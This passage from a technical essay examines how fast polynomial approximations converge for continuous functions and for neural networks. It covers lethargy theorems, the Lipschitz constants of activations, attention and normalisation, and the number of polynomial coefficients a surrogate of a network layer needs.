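| 729 to 177,146 | 1/8 | 0.105 |
| 177,147 to about 10.5 billion | 1/16 | 0.057 |
| about 10.5 billion to 3.6 × 10^19 | 1/32 | 0.030 |

An error below 0.1 requires degree 177,147, and an error below 0.01 requires a degree of about 4.4 × 10^38. For |x|, degrees of 4 and about 28 are enough, respectively.

Measuring the average error instead hardly helps, because this function oscillates everywhere, whereas a corner affects only a small part of the interval. If the inputs are cosines of a uniformly random angle, the root-mean-square error is about 0.41 times the uniform error at every degree from 9 up. R² is 0.984 at degree 729 and doesn't reach 0.999 until degree 10.5 billion.

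These are the errors of the best polynomials, but standard fitting methods may not converge at all when the function is only continuous. Pinkus recounts a 1914 result of Georg Faber about interpolation, which fits a polynomial through the function's values at n + 1 points. For any choice of points at each degree, some continuous function has interpolating polynomials that fail to converge to it uniformly. Truncated Chebyshev series can fail too. Their error can exceed the best error by a factor that grows like log n, and the best error may fall more slowly than 1/log n. Lipót Fejér showed in 1900 that averaging the truncated Fourier series restores convergence for every continuous periodic function. With this averaging, however, the error never falls faster than order 1/n unless the function is constant.

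### Other families of approximations

Replacing polynomials with another family does not remove the problem. In 1964 Harold Shapiro extended the lethargy theorem to any Banach space (a vector space with a measure of length and no missing limits). For any strictly growing chain of closed subspaces and any sequence d_n that tends to zero, some element of the space has distances from the subspaces that no constant multiple of d_n bounds. I. S. Tyuriemskih later found elements whose distances tend to zero but are at least d_n at every step. According to Aksoy, Sergei Konyagin showed in 2013 that the distances can also be kept below 8d_n.

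In *Subspace Condition for Bernstein's Lethargy Theorem*, Aksoy, Al-Ansari and colleagues (2016) state that Bernstein's exact version, with distances equal to d_n, holds for every nested sequence of finite-dimensional subspaces. Such sequences include polynomials in several inputs. Aksoy and Peng write that Hilbert spaces are the only infinite-dimensional spaces where the exact version is known to hold for arbitrary closed subspaces.

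For mean-squared error, which is the Hilbert space case, the function can be built from polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2, … that are uncorrelated under the input distribution and have mean square 1. The polynomial of degree n has coefficient √(d_{n−1}² − d_n²). The squared error at degree n is the sum of the squares of all later coefficients, which telescopes to d_n². But the resulting function need not be continuous.

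### One bad point is enough

The Chebyshev example is rough throughout the interval, but a slow function can be smooth almost everywhere. Almira (2010), in *A Lethargy Result for Real Analytic Functions*, constructed functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that are continuous everywhere and analytic except at 0, with errors that fall as slowly as desired. *Shapiro's Theorem for subspaces* (2010) includes existence results of this kind, but Almira's functions have an explicit form:

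f(t) = e(1/t) · cos(2π/t) for t > 0, and f(0) = 0.

Here e(s) is a function of s = 1/t, not the constant 2.718. The cosine equals 1 when 1/t is a whole number and −1 halfway between whole numbers, so it oscillates infinitely many times near 0. The factor e(1/t) sets the height of these oscillations. It must shrink to zero for f to be continuous at 0, but it can shrink very slowly.

De la Vallée Poussin proved that if f alternates in sign at n + 2 points and has absolute value at least δ at each of them, then E_n(f) ≥ δ. The proof counts sign changes in the same way as for the Chebyshev sum. Almira's function alternates in this way at the points where 1/t = 1, 3/2, 2, …, (n + 3)/2, so its error at degree n is at least the smallest value of e(s) for s between 1 and (n + 3)/2.

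For a logarithmic rate, e(s) = 1/(1 + ln s) is slow enough. This makes

f(t) = cos(2π/t) / (1 + ln(1/t)), with E_n(f) ≥ 1 / (1 + ln((n + 3)/2)).

The error is at least 0.20 at degree 100, 0.13 at degree 1000 and 0.07 at degree one million. An error below 0.01 requires a degree of at least 10^43. For an arbitrary target sequence, Almira draws a piecewise-linear curve that stays above the target. He then uses a 1927 theorem of Torsten Carleman to find an analytic function e(s) that is within a third of the curve's height at every point.

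The square root is also analytic everywhere except at 0, yet its approximation error falls like 1/n. Polynomials can be very steep near the end of an interval, as √x requires. Steepness does not help with Almira's function because a polynomial of degree n can change sign at most n times.

On the interval from 0.01 to 1, the logarithmic example is analytic, so its error eventually falls geometrically, with a Bernstein parameter ρ of about 1.22. On the full interval from 0 to 1, the error falls more slowly than 1/ln n. A smoothness condition that guarantees a rate must therefore hold over the whole set of inputs. The bad point can also be in the interior. With several inputs, Almira substitutes x₁² + x₂² + … for t and gets a function on a cube that is analytic except at the centre, and its error falls just as slowly. The same construction also gives functions that ratios of polynomials approximate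 slowly, even though such ratios do better than polynomials on |x|.

### The exact condition for a common rate

Derivatives are not necessary for a rate, any more than derivatives at most points are sufficient. Put the degrees 3, 9, 27, 81, … into the Chebyshev sum. With x = cos θ, it becomes

cos(3θ)/2 + cos(9θ)/4 + cos(27θ)/8 + …,

which is the kind of series Weierstrass used in 1872 to show that a continuous function can have no derivative anywhere. This function has no derivative at any point inside the interval, but its error is below 2/n^0.63, and degree 2187 brings it down to 0.008.

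When a function f is only continuous, the error bound depends on its modulus of continuity ω(f, t). Consider a class of continuous functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs, with all values between −B and B. The class shares a modulus of continuity if a single function ω(t), which tends to zero with t, satisfies ω(f, t) ≤ ω(t) for every f in the class. This happens if and only if there is a sequence ε_n tending to zero with E_n(f) ≤ ε_n for every f in the class.

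Suppose first that the class shares a modulus. On the interval from −1 to 1, Jackson's theorem gives the same bound for every f, E_n(f) ≤ 6ω(1/n). On other closed and bounded sets, including those with several inputs, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem implies that for any δ > 0 the class contains finitely many functions such that every other member is within δ of one of them. By Weierstrass's theorem, each of these has a polynomial within δ. If N is the highest degree among those polynomials, every function in the class has a polynomial of degree at most N within 2δ. This proves that a common rate exists but, unlike Jackson's theorem, gives no formula for N.

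Conversely, suppose the class has a common rate ε_n, so that every f in it is within ε_n of a polynomial of degree n. These polynomials are bounded by B + ε_n in absolute value, so their coefficients are bounded too. Since each has only finitely many coefficients, for any δ > 0 we can choose finitely many of the polynomials so that each of the others is within δ of one of them. Every f in the class is then within ε_n + δ of one of the chosen polynomials. Since ε_n tends to zero and δ can be as small as we like, every sequence of functions in the class has a uniformly convergent subsequence. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the class must share a modulus of continuity.

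On the interval from −1 to 1, we can write the modulus down. A polynomial of degree n has slope at most n² times its largest absolute value, so

ω(f, t) ≤ 2ε_n + n²(B + ε_n)t for every n.

If B = 1 and ε_n = 1/n, choosing n = 100 shows that no function in the class changes by more than 0.0301 between inputs a millionth apart. The converse fails without the bound B, because straight lines through the origin have zero error from degree 1 onwards but can be arbitrarily steep.

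### What the condition means for networks

Any finite network built from Lipschitz parts is Lipschitz, because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best polynomial approximation of degree at most n therefore has error at most πL/(2(n + 1)), where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. This rules out the arbitrarily slow convergence that Bernstein's theorem allows for continuous functions in general, even if the network has many ReLU corners.

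The class of all networks is different because L has no upper limit. Consider

g_k(x) = ReLU(kx + 1) − ReLU(kx − 1) − 1,

which is −1 to the left of −1/k, 1 to the right of 1/k, and a straight ramp in between. It has two hidden neurons and Lipschitz constant k. A polynomial with an error below 1 has values between −2 and 2, so near the middle of the interval Bernstein's inequality limits its slope to about 2n. It can climb by only about 4n/k over the ramp, which makes its error at least about 1 − 2n/k. With k equal to one million, the error is still about 0.8 or more at degree 100,000. For any fixed degree, a large enough k pushes the error as close to 1 as we like.

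So each network has an error of order 1/n, but no single constant works for all of them. Making the activation function smooth doesn't help, since tanh(kx) has an equally steep ramp. *Negative results for feedforward neural networks* describes a more extreme example by Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov. They constructed an infinitely differentiable S-shaped activation function that lets networks with two hidden neurons approximate any continuous function of one input as closely as desired on any bounded interval. The polynomial approximation errors of some continuous functions shrink arbitrarily slowly, so even this small class of smooth networks has no common error rate.

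To guarantee an error rate, we need to know in advance a limit on how fast the output can change. Fixing the number of neurons doesn't provide one. Limiting the weights as well gives the networks a common Lipschitz constant, though that constant can grow exponentially with depth, as it does for the sawtooth networks in the next section. Any other modulus of continuity can also serve as the limit, since Jackson's theorem holds for all of them.

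A Lipschitz bound is enough for an error rate of 1/n, so differentiability matters only for faster rates. Pinkus describes a measure that Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1936, the smallest worst-case error that any n-dimensional linear family can achieve over a class of functions. For functions with slopes of at most 1, this error is of order 1/n, so polynomials are already as good as any other such family, up to a constant factor.

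### Are slow functions relevant to trained models?

Polynomials approximate functions like cos(2π/t)/(1 + ln(1/t)) slowly. Nobody trains a network to compute this one, but such slow functions are typical among continuous functions. Shapiro's proof shows why, and *Approximation schemes satisfying Shapiro's Theorem* (Almira and Oikhberg, 2010) gives a version that also covers nonlinear families. Fix a rate ε_n and a constant m, and collect all functions whose error is at most m·ε_n at every degree. If this set contained a small ball around some function, rescaling would bound the error of every continuous function by one rate times the function's size, which is impossible. So the set has no interior. The union over all m is meagre and has no interior either, so there is a slow function arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

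This has little bearing on trained networks, which belong to the meagre set. Networks with Lipschitz parts all have errors of order 1/n, which is unusual among continuous functions. *Shapiro's Theorem for subspaces* also shows that small enough families avoid lethargy. One sequence ε_n bounds the errors of all finite combinations of a countable list of functions, up to a constant that depends on the combination. Being close to a slow function is also harmless if the tolerance is loose. For example, if s is a slow function with values between −1 and 1, the error of x + 0.001·s(x) falls very slowly, but the polynomial x is always within 0.001 of that function.

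The objection is weaker at the degrees people can actually use. The first four terms of the slow Chebyshev sum form a polynomial, which is analytic everywhere and has zero error from degree 177,147 onwards. But its error is still 3/16 at degree 728 and 1/16 at degree 177,146. For anyone hoping to read a surrogate of degree 2 or 3, this polynomial is as bad as a function whose error keeps falling slowly at every degree. It is also extremely steep, with a Lipschitz constant of about two billion.

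For a trained network, the guarantee therefore depends on the size of L. The Lipschitz bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 at degree 157 if L = 10, but only at degree 15,707 if L = 1000.

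## How smooth are neural networks, and what degree do they need?

For any network with one input built from Lipschitz parts, the best polynomial approximation of degree n has an error of order 1/n or better. How much better depends on the activation function, the size of the weights and the number of layers. A single neuron with one input between −1 and 1 shows the effects of the activation function and weight size.

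### ReLU networks

For a single ReLU, the best approximation error at degree n is about 0.14/n, half that of |x|. An error of 0.01 needs degree 14, and 0.001 needs about 140. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output, and therefore the error, by the same number, so ReLU(50x) needs a degree of about 700 for an error of 0.01.

Adding neurons or layers cannot improve the rate unless it removes every corner. Suppose a ReLU network's output has a corner on a straight line through its domain, and the slope along the line changes by J there. Suppose also that the line stays inside the domain and meets no other corner within a distance h on either side. Along this line, a polynomial of degree n in several inputs becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most n. Within h of the corner, the network equals a linear function plus J/2 times the distance to the corner. Every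 polynomial of degree n therefore differs from the network by at least about 0.14 · h · |J| / n somewhere on that stretch.

The ReLU version of the two-input network from the first section is ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Along the line y = 1/2, the output is 0 up to x = −1/2, rises with slope 1 until x = 1/2, and then stays at 1. The first corner has J = 1 and h = 1/2, so the error is at least about 0.07/n.

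Between the corners, a degree-1 polynomial matches a ReLU network exactly. The example network equals 2y where x + y and x − y are both positive, x + y where only the first is positive, y − x where only the second is, and 0 elsewhere. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this property to interpret ReLU classifiers. The method records which hidden neurons are on for a given input. With that pattern fixed, each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so all the layers combine into one table of weights and one list of constants. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and the class scores before the final softmax are exactly linear on it.

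This gives a perfect surrogate for one region at a time. But a network with N hidden neurons can have up to 2^N patterns, and a single polynomial has to fit all the regions.

### The tanh calculation

Tanh has no corners, and its error falls geometrically. To find the rate for a neuron tanh(wx), write it as sinh(wx)/cosh(wx). The denominator is zero when e^(2wx) = −1, which happens when wx is an odd multiple of iπ/2. The poles nearest to the interval are therefore at

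x = ±iπ/(2w).

The Bernstein ellipse with parameter ρ reaches a height of (ρ − 1/ρ)/2 above the interval. Setting this equal to π/(2w) and solving for ρ gives

ρ = π/(2w) + √(1 + π²/(4w²)).

For w = 1, 5 and 50, ρ is 3.43, 1.36 and 1.03. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 requires raising the degree by ln 100 / ln ρ, which is about 4, 15 and 147 respectively.

We can also estimate the error itself. Near its pole in the upper half-plane, tanh(wx) behaves like 1/w divided by the distance to the pole. At high degrees only this pole and its mirror image matter, because the next pair is three times as far away. For one such pair, the error curve of the best polynomial has the form E · cos(nθ + ψ(θ)), where x = cos θ and the phase ψ rises by 2π as θ goes from 0 to π. The curve reaches E and −E alternately at n + 3 points, which is more than enough to prove that the polynomial is the best one.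 Matching its strength at the pole then fixes E:

E_n ≈ (2/π) · ρ^(−n) / (1 + π²/(4w²)) for odd n.

Even degrees bring no improvement because tanh is an odd function. For w = 1 the formula gives 0.0045 at degree 3.

A bias helps if it moves the steep part of the curve towards an end of the interval. The poles of tanh(5x + 5) are at −1 ± 0.31i, so ρ is 1.78, compared with 1.36 for tanh(5x). Reducing the error a hundredfold then requires raising the degree by 8 instead of 15.

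If the input runs from −B to B, wB takes the place of w. This matters for recent language models that use tanh instead of normalisation, the step that rescales each vector of activations to a standard size. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such replacement, Dynamic Tanh, which uses tanh(αx) with a single learned α. Activations can still grow from layer to layer, so wB can grow too. The paper's own method divides the input by a multiple of its spread before applying tanh. In the exact form of this method, at least 99% of the coordinates enter tanh between −λ and λ, for a λ chosen in advance. For those coordinates, tanh is no harder to approximate than tanh(λx) on the standard interval, but dividing by the spread is not a polynomial operation either.

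### SiLU and GELU

SiLU reduces to the same calculation, because

SiLU(t) = t/2 + (t/2) · tanh(t/2).

SiLU(wx) depends on tanh(wx/2), so its nearest poles are at ±iπ/w, twice as far from the real axis as those of tanh(wx). For w = 1, 5 and 50, the error shrinks by an average factor per degree, ρ, of about 6.44, 1.81 and 1.06. Cutting the error a hundredfold therefore means raising the degree by about 2.5, 8 and 73, respectively. At even degrees n, the error is about ρ^(−n) / (1 + π²/w²).

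GELU(t) = t · Φ(t) has no poles at all. Φ is the integral of a bell curve, and it equals its power series everywhere in the complex plane. The error must eventually fall faster than any geometric rate, but with large weights this takes a while. The bell curve e^(−t²/2) turns into e^(s²/2) at the imaginary point t = is, so GELU(wx) becomes enormous a short way off the real line. An ellipse of small height δ gives an error bound of roughly e^(w²δ²/2 − nδ). The best choice is δ = n/w², which makes the bound about

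e^(−n²/(2w²)).

With w = 50, this factor is 0.98 at degree 10, 0.61 at degree 50 and 0.01 at degree 150. Smoothness barely reduces the error until the degree is comparable to w, and below that the error falls as slowly as it does for ReLU.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, rescale an activation function φ to φ(st)/s, which keeps its steepest slope fixed. Rescaling SiLU gives the swish family, which approaches ReLU as s grows, as does the rescaled GELU. The gap from ReLU is at most 0.17/s for GELU and 0.28/s for SiLU, so if a polynomial isn't accurate enough to resolve that gap, fitting either function is effectively the same as fitting ReLU.

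The table gives the lowest degree that reaches each error on the interval from −1 to 1. Degrees of 50 and above are approximate.

| Function | ρ | Degree for 0.1 | Degree for 0.01 | Degree for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 3.43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| tanh(5x) | 1.36 | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| tanh(50x) | 1.03 | 60 | 130 | 210 |
| SiLU(x) | 6.44 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SiLU(5x) | 1.81 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| SiLU(50x) | 1.06 | 38 | 74 | 110 |
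| GELU(x) | unlimited | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GELU(5x) | unlimited | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| GELU(50x) | unlimited | 50 | 105 | 145 |
| ReLU(x) | none | 2 | 14 | 140 |
| ReLU(5x) | none | 8 | 70 | 700 |
| ReLU(50x) | none | 70 | 700 | 7000 |

With w = 50 and a tolerance of 1, which is 2% of the largest output, SiLU, GELU and ReLU all need degree 8. SiLU and GELU need a lower degree than ReLU only at tighter tolerances. Because GELU has a sharper bend than SiLU, its error is larger until a degree of about 250, where both errors are around one ten-millionth. Above that degree, GELU has the smaller error.

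For a single neuron, the size of the weights matters more than the choice between GELU and SiLU. A quadratic approximates either one well if the weighted sum stays between −1 and 1, but it can't meet a tight tolerance if the sum ranges from −50 to 50.

### Sawtooth networks

Depth can make the required degree grow much faster than weights do in a single layer. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built the standard example from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it there:

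T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2).

Feeding the output of T back into T produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the same tent backwards. Each further copy of T doubles the number of tents. With k copies, the network has 2k ReLUs, and its graph is a sawtooth with 2^k pieces that alternately rise and fall.

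The constant 1/2 approximates this sawtooth with a maximum error of 1/2, and no polynomial of degree below 2^k does better. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at the 2^k + 1 points 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k, …, 1. If a polynomial q had a maximum error below 1/2, q − 1/2 would change sign at least 2^k times, so q would have degree at least 2^k.

With k = 10 composed tents, the network has 20 ReLUs, and no polynomial of degree up to 1023 approximates it with small worst-case error. With k = 20, it has 40 ReLUs, and the same is true for every degree up to 1,048,575. Composing tents also makes low-degree approximation worse in mean-squared error. If inputs are spread evenly, the best quadratic explains 94% of the variance of one tent, 5.9% for two composed tents and 0.37% for three.

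Telgarsky showed that a two-layer network needs a number of neurons exponential in k to match the sawtooth. This is because adding two piecewise-linear functions gives at most the sum of their numbers of pieces, while composing them can give the product.

The construction also works without straight lines and corners. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) proves a version for any continuous function that rises steadily from 0 to a single peak of height 1 and then falls steadily back to 0. One example is the quadratic 4x(1 − x). Composing it with itself k times gives a polynomial of degree 2^k, and the same count of sign changes shows that no polynomial of lower degree approximates it better than the constant 1/2 does. A network can therefore need a high-degree polynomial even if all its layers are smooth.

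The oscillation does depend on the scale of the weights. If we halve the height of the tent, its output never passes 1/2. The next tent leaves values in that range unchanged, so any number of copies gives the same result as one. Nakhleh and Nowak prove a more general result for ReLU networks with one input. For the output and each neuron after the first layer, they require the absolute values of the incoming weights to sum to at most 1. The first layer's weights and biases must lie between −1 and 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, the slope of such a network changes by at most 2 in total, however many layers it has. Splitting the function into its corners then shows that the best polynomial of degree n has an error of at most about 0.56/n at any depth. By Nakhleh and Nowak's measure of weight size, the sawtooth has size at least (2^k − 1) · 2^k, which is over a million for k = 10.

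Ordinary training does not impose that limit, but the result still shifts the focus from the number of layers to how much the layers together can stretch their inputs.

### How to bound a network's Lipschitz constant

The sawtooth has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2^k. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz bound guarantees an error below 1/2 once the degree exceeds about 1.57 · 2^k, and achieving that error requires a degree of at least 2^k. A good estimate of the Lipschitz constant therefore gives a good estimate of the required degree here.

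The usual way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. A weight matrix stretches vectors by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. An activation function stretches differences by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh, 1.10 for SiLU and 1.13 for GELU. The SiLU network from the first section has two weight matrices with spectral norm √2 each, so its bound is √2 × 1.10 × √2 = 2.2. In this case, the bound equals the network's exact Lipschitz constant.

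Products are rarely this tight, because the directions one layer stretches most need not be the ones the next layer stretches most. Each tent map in the sawtooth has input weights with norm √2 and output weights with norm √20, which multiply to 6.3, but its steepest slope is 2. After ten copies, the product is 102,400,000 and the true constant is 1024. A surrogate degree based on the product would therefore be 100,000 times too high.

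Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) both credit this result to Virmaux and Scaman. The linear regions of a ReLU network give some intuition for why it is hard. Within each region, the slope is fixed and easy to compute. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest of these slopes, but there may be exponentially many regions, and it is hard to tell which patterns of active neurons can actually occur.

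Bounds on a network's slope can be tighter over a small part of the input space. For one test network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), the product of layer norms was 3.07 × 10^10, while the method's proven bounds for small regions were far lower. These bounds dropped sharply once the radius was about 1/25 for the more accurate version and 1/125 for the faster one, and approached the slope at the centre of the region, which is the lowest value any valid bound could have. A polynomial surrogate may therefore have a useful guarantee near one input even if the global guarantee is too loose to be useful.

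Two networks with about the same accuracy can have very different Lipschitz bounds. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two networks without attention layers to classify small images. Both reached about 45% accuracy, but the bound was 7618.8 for the network trained with ordinary weight decay and 15.2 for the one trained with a cap on its singular values. These are upper bounds, so the true Lipschitz constants could be closer together.

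### Attention, gates and normalisation

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain several parts that have no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The first is attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the vectors of other tokens. For tokens x₁, …, x_N, the i-th output is

V · (P_i1 x₁ + … + P_iN x_N),

where V is a table of weights. The numbers P_i1, …, P_iN come from applying softmax to the scores x_iᵀA x_j, where A is another table of weights. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum.

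Softmax is not the problem. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that it never changes by more than half as much as its input. On attention scores from real prompts, the largest measured ratios were 0.4995 for the language model Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 for GPT-2. The trouble is that the scores multiply one token by another. Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, and A = V = 1. The first output is

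(x₁ e^(x₁²) + x₂ e^(x₁x₂)) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂)).

At x₁ = 0, its slope with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. This is 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and 2500.5 when x₂ = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves the general result and notes that attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, though it may be very large.

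Castin and colleagues worked out how large. If no token is longer than R, the constant is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N),

where ‖·‖ is the spectral norm and A includes the usual scaling. The bound grows like the square root of the number of tokens, and for sequence lengths in actual use some inputs really do reach that growth rate. On excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* with up to 100 tokens, Castin and colleagues found slower growth in the language model BERT, close to N^(1/4). In pretrained GPT-2, growth could be faster than √N, apparently because tokens in longer inputs also had larger vectors.

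Bounded attention is analytic, so the tanh calculation also applies to it. With two tokens whose scores differ by u, the first token gets weight 1/2 + tanh(u/2)/2. If u stays between −10 and 10, substituting u = 10x turns tanh(u/2) into tanh(5x), and a polynomial of degree 11 in u gives the weight to within 0.01. The score difference is quadratic in the tokens, so the degree in the tokens is higher.

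Many language models replace plain hidden layers with gated layers, which pass one weighted sum through an activation function and multiply the result by another weighted sum, as in SiLU(a·x) · (b·x). Without the SiLU, this is a bilinear layer, which is exactly quadratic. The gated layer's output grows like the square of the input, so it again has no global Lipschitz constant. For inputs of length at most R, the slope is at most about 2.1 · R · |a| · |b|.

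Normalisation fails for small inputs instead. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a vector by its root-mean-square value, so that all its outputs have the same length. Two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions end up far apart, so the slope grows without bound near zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average first, has the same problem when a token's entries are nearly equal. Software usually adds a small constant ε under the square root, which limits the slope of RMSNorm to 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

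This is less serious for polynomial approximation than it looks, provided that the hidden vectors stay away from zero. Along a straight line whose closest point to zero is at distance r, the length of the vector is √(t² + r²), where t is the position along the line measured from that point. This function stops being analytic at t = ±ir. If r is at least half the length of the relevant segment, ρ is at least 2.41. Normalisation also bounds the size of the tokens that enter attention, which gives the attention layer a finite constant on those inputs.

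### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a transformer can work well when its Lipschitz constant is forced to be small, using a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text. They removed normalisation, divided GELU by its steepest slope, and reduced the scale of the attention scores. They also changed the residual connections, which normally add each block's output to its input, into weighted averages of the two. After every training step, they capped the spectral norm of each weight matrix, rescaled for the matrix's dimensions, at a chosen value.

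To compute the overall bound, they first bounded the size of the activations layer by layer, since the attention bound depends on that size. They then tracked the Lipschitz bound through the network. If the bound is L before a block whose own bound is K, and the residual connection gives the block weight α, the bound after the block is at most (1 − α)L + αLK. When K is greater than 1, the bound compounds with depth.

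| Cap on weights | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| No cap, standard architecture | none | 39.4% |

The model with a cap of 16 also used four times as much training text as the standard one. A much smaller transformer did better under a tight limit, reaching 60% accuracy on text by Shakespeare with a bound below 2.

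A bound of 10^264 gives no useful guarantee at any degree that a computer could store. The network itself may be less steep than the bound allows. Its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, and Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their bounds are loose. Still, the experiment shows that current methods cannot combine a small provable constant with ordinary accuracy at this scale.

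*BlockCert* (2025) certified local Lipschitz bounds for selected layers of the small language model TinyLlama, but its global error bound assumes constants that nobody can yet prove for every block of a real transformer. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* gets a Lipschitz constant of 1 by changing the architecture, but that constant covers only changes to one token, the query, with the rest of the context fixed. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer with robustness guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

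### Measuring smoothness by frequency

A Lipschitz constant depends on the single steepest place in the input space. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose an average measure for image classifiers. They compute the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, which is itself an image, and split it into spatial frequencies. The expected frequency is

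EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of the gradient's power at frequency ω. A grainy gradient image has a high value and a smooth one has a low value.

To isolate the effect of the activation function, they trained convolutional networks that differed only in how sharply that function bends. The smooth version of ReLU was ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. On photographs from ten classes, the expected frequency was 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ for ReLU and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ for the smooth version with β = 0.9. Across four datasets, the expected frequency generally rose with β. The activation function therefore affects the trained network as a whole, not only the shape of individual neurons.

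Expected frequency can't be converted into a polynomial degree, because it describes how the gradient varies from pixel to pixel within one image, while the degree depends on how the output varies as the image changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect these two kinds of variation with a theorem about the highest frequencies, but the theorem assumes that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and relies on an idealised model of trained networks.

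Their second measure is more relevant to surrogates. Several popular methods for explaining an image classifier implicitly replace it with a smoother function. The second measure is the squared difference between the gradients of the classifier and its replacement, which represents what the explanation loses. They estimate it by the change in expected frequency. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, changed the expected frequency by 0.104 for the ReLU network but only 0.005 for the smooth network. A low-degree polynomial is also a smoother replacement, so it should lose less when the original network is smooth.

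Architecture also affects smoothness. For networks trained on the image dataset ImageNet, the expected frequency was 0.263 for ResNet50, a convolutional network with ReLU, and 0.222 for ViT-B16, a transformer with GELU. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared ReLU and GELU versions of the transformer and concluded that its architecture contributed more to its smoothness than its activation function did.

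## What does the number of inputs do to the answer?

Adding inputs can raise the degree a surrogate needs to reach a given error, and it always increases the number of coefficients at a given degree. Small weights can keep the degree low regardless of the number of inputs, but limiting the number of coefficients requires restricting which terms the polynomial may contain.

### Jackson's theorem in many variables

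Jackson's theorem keeps its form on the cube where each of d inputs lies between −1 and 1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Approximation*, show that for every continuous function f and every n there is a polynomial p, of degree at most n in each variable, with

|f(x) − p(x)| ≤ C · d · ω̃(f, 1/n) everywhere on the cube.

The constant C is the same for all functions and all dimensions. The modulus ω̃ is Ditzian and Totik's version, whose steps shrink near the faces of the cube.

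The construction smooths f along one variable at a time. Averaging f along x₁ against a Jackson-type kernel, with the other inputs held fixed, gives a polynomial of degree n in x₁. Averaging the result along x₂ makes it a polynomial in x₂ as well, and the process continues through x_d. An average of errors never exceeds the largest one, so later steps do not magnify earlier errors. The total error is therefore at most the sum of d one-variable errors, which explains the factor d. Li and colleagues describe p as having total degree n, but their formula includes products in which every variable has degree n, so the total degree can reach nd.

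For Lipschitz functions, *Moments Finiteness Problem and Center Problem for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2013) gives an explicit error bound of πdL/n, where L limits the slope along each axis. If L limits the slope in every direction, the error grows more slowly with d. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) multiplies the d one-variable kernels together and smooths in all variables at once. This shifts each input by a distance of order √d/n, so the error is of order √d · L/n. Reaching an error of ε therefore requires a total degree of order d^(3/2) · L/ε, the same order as in a theorem by Michael Ganzburg that *Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009) uses.

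Some growth with d is unavoidable. The function |x₁ + … + x_d|/√d has Lipschitz constant 1. It equals |t| along the main diagonal of the cube, where t runs from −√d to √d, so a polynomial of total degree N has an error of at least about 0.28√d/N. The diagonal also matters for analytic functions, for which Li and colleagues use a theorem by Trefethen in which the error falls roughly like ρ^(−n/√d). With ρ = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes 3.3 extra degrees for one input and about 92 for 768 inputs.

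Vilmos Totik proved a Jackson-type bound for general polytopes in 2020, with a constant that depends on the polytope. Li and colleagues instead cover the polytope with parallelepipeds, apply the cube theorem to each, and join the pieces with a ReLU network. The result is another network, so it can't serve as a polynomial surrogate.

### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree n in d variables has C(d + n, n) coefficients, the number of ways to choose n things from d + n.

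| Inputs | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 36 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 19,448 |
| 50 | 1,326 | 23,426 | 264,385,836 |
| 768 | 296,065 | 76,088,705 | about 3.2 × 10^16 |

The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token by 768 numbers, and each of its hidden layers also has 768 outputs. Even at degree 2, a full polynomial surrogate for one layer has about 227 million coefficients, about 48 times as many as the layer's roughly 4.7 million weights.

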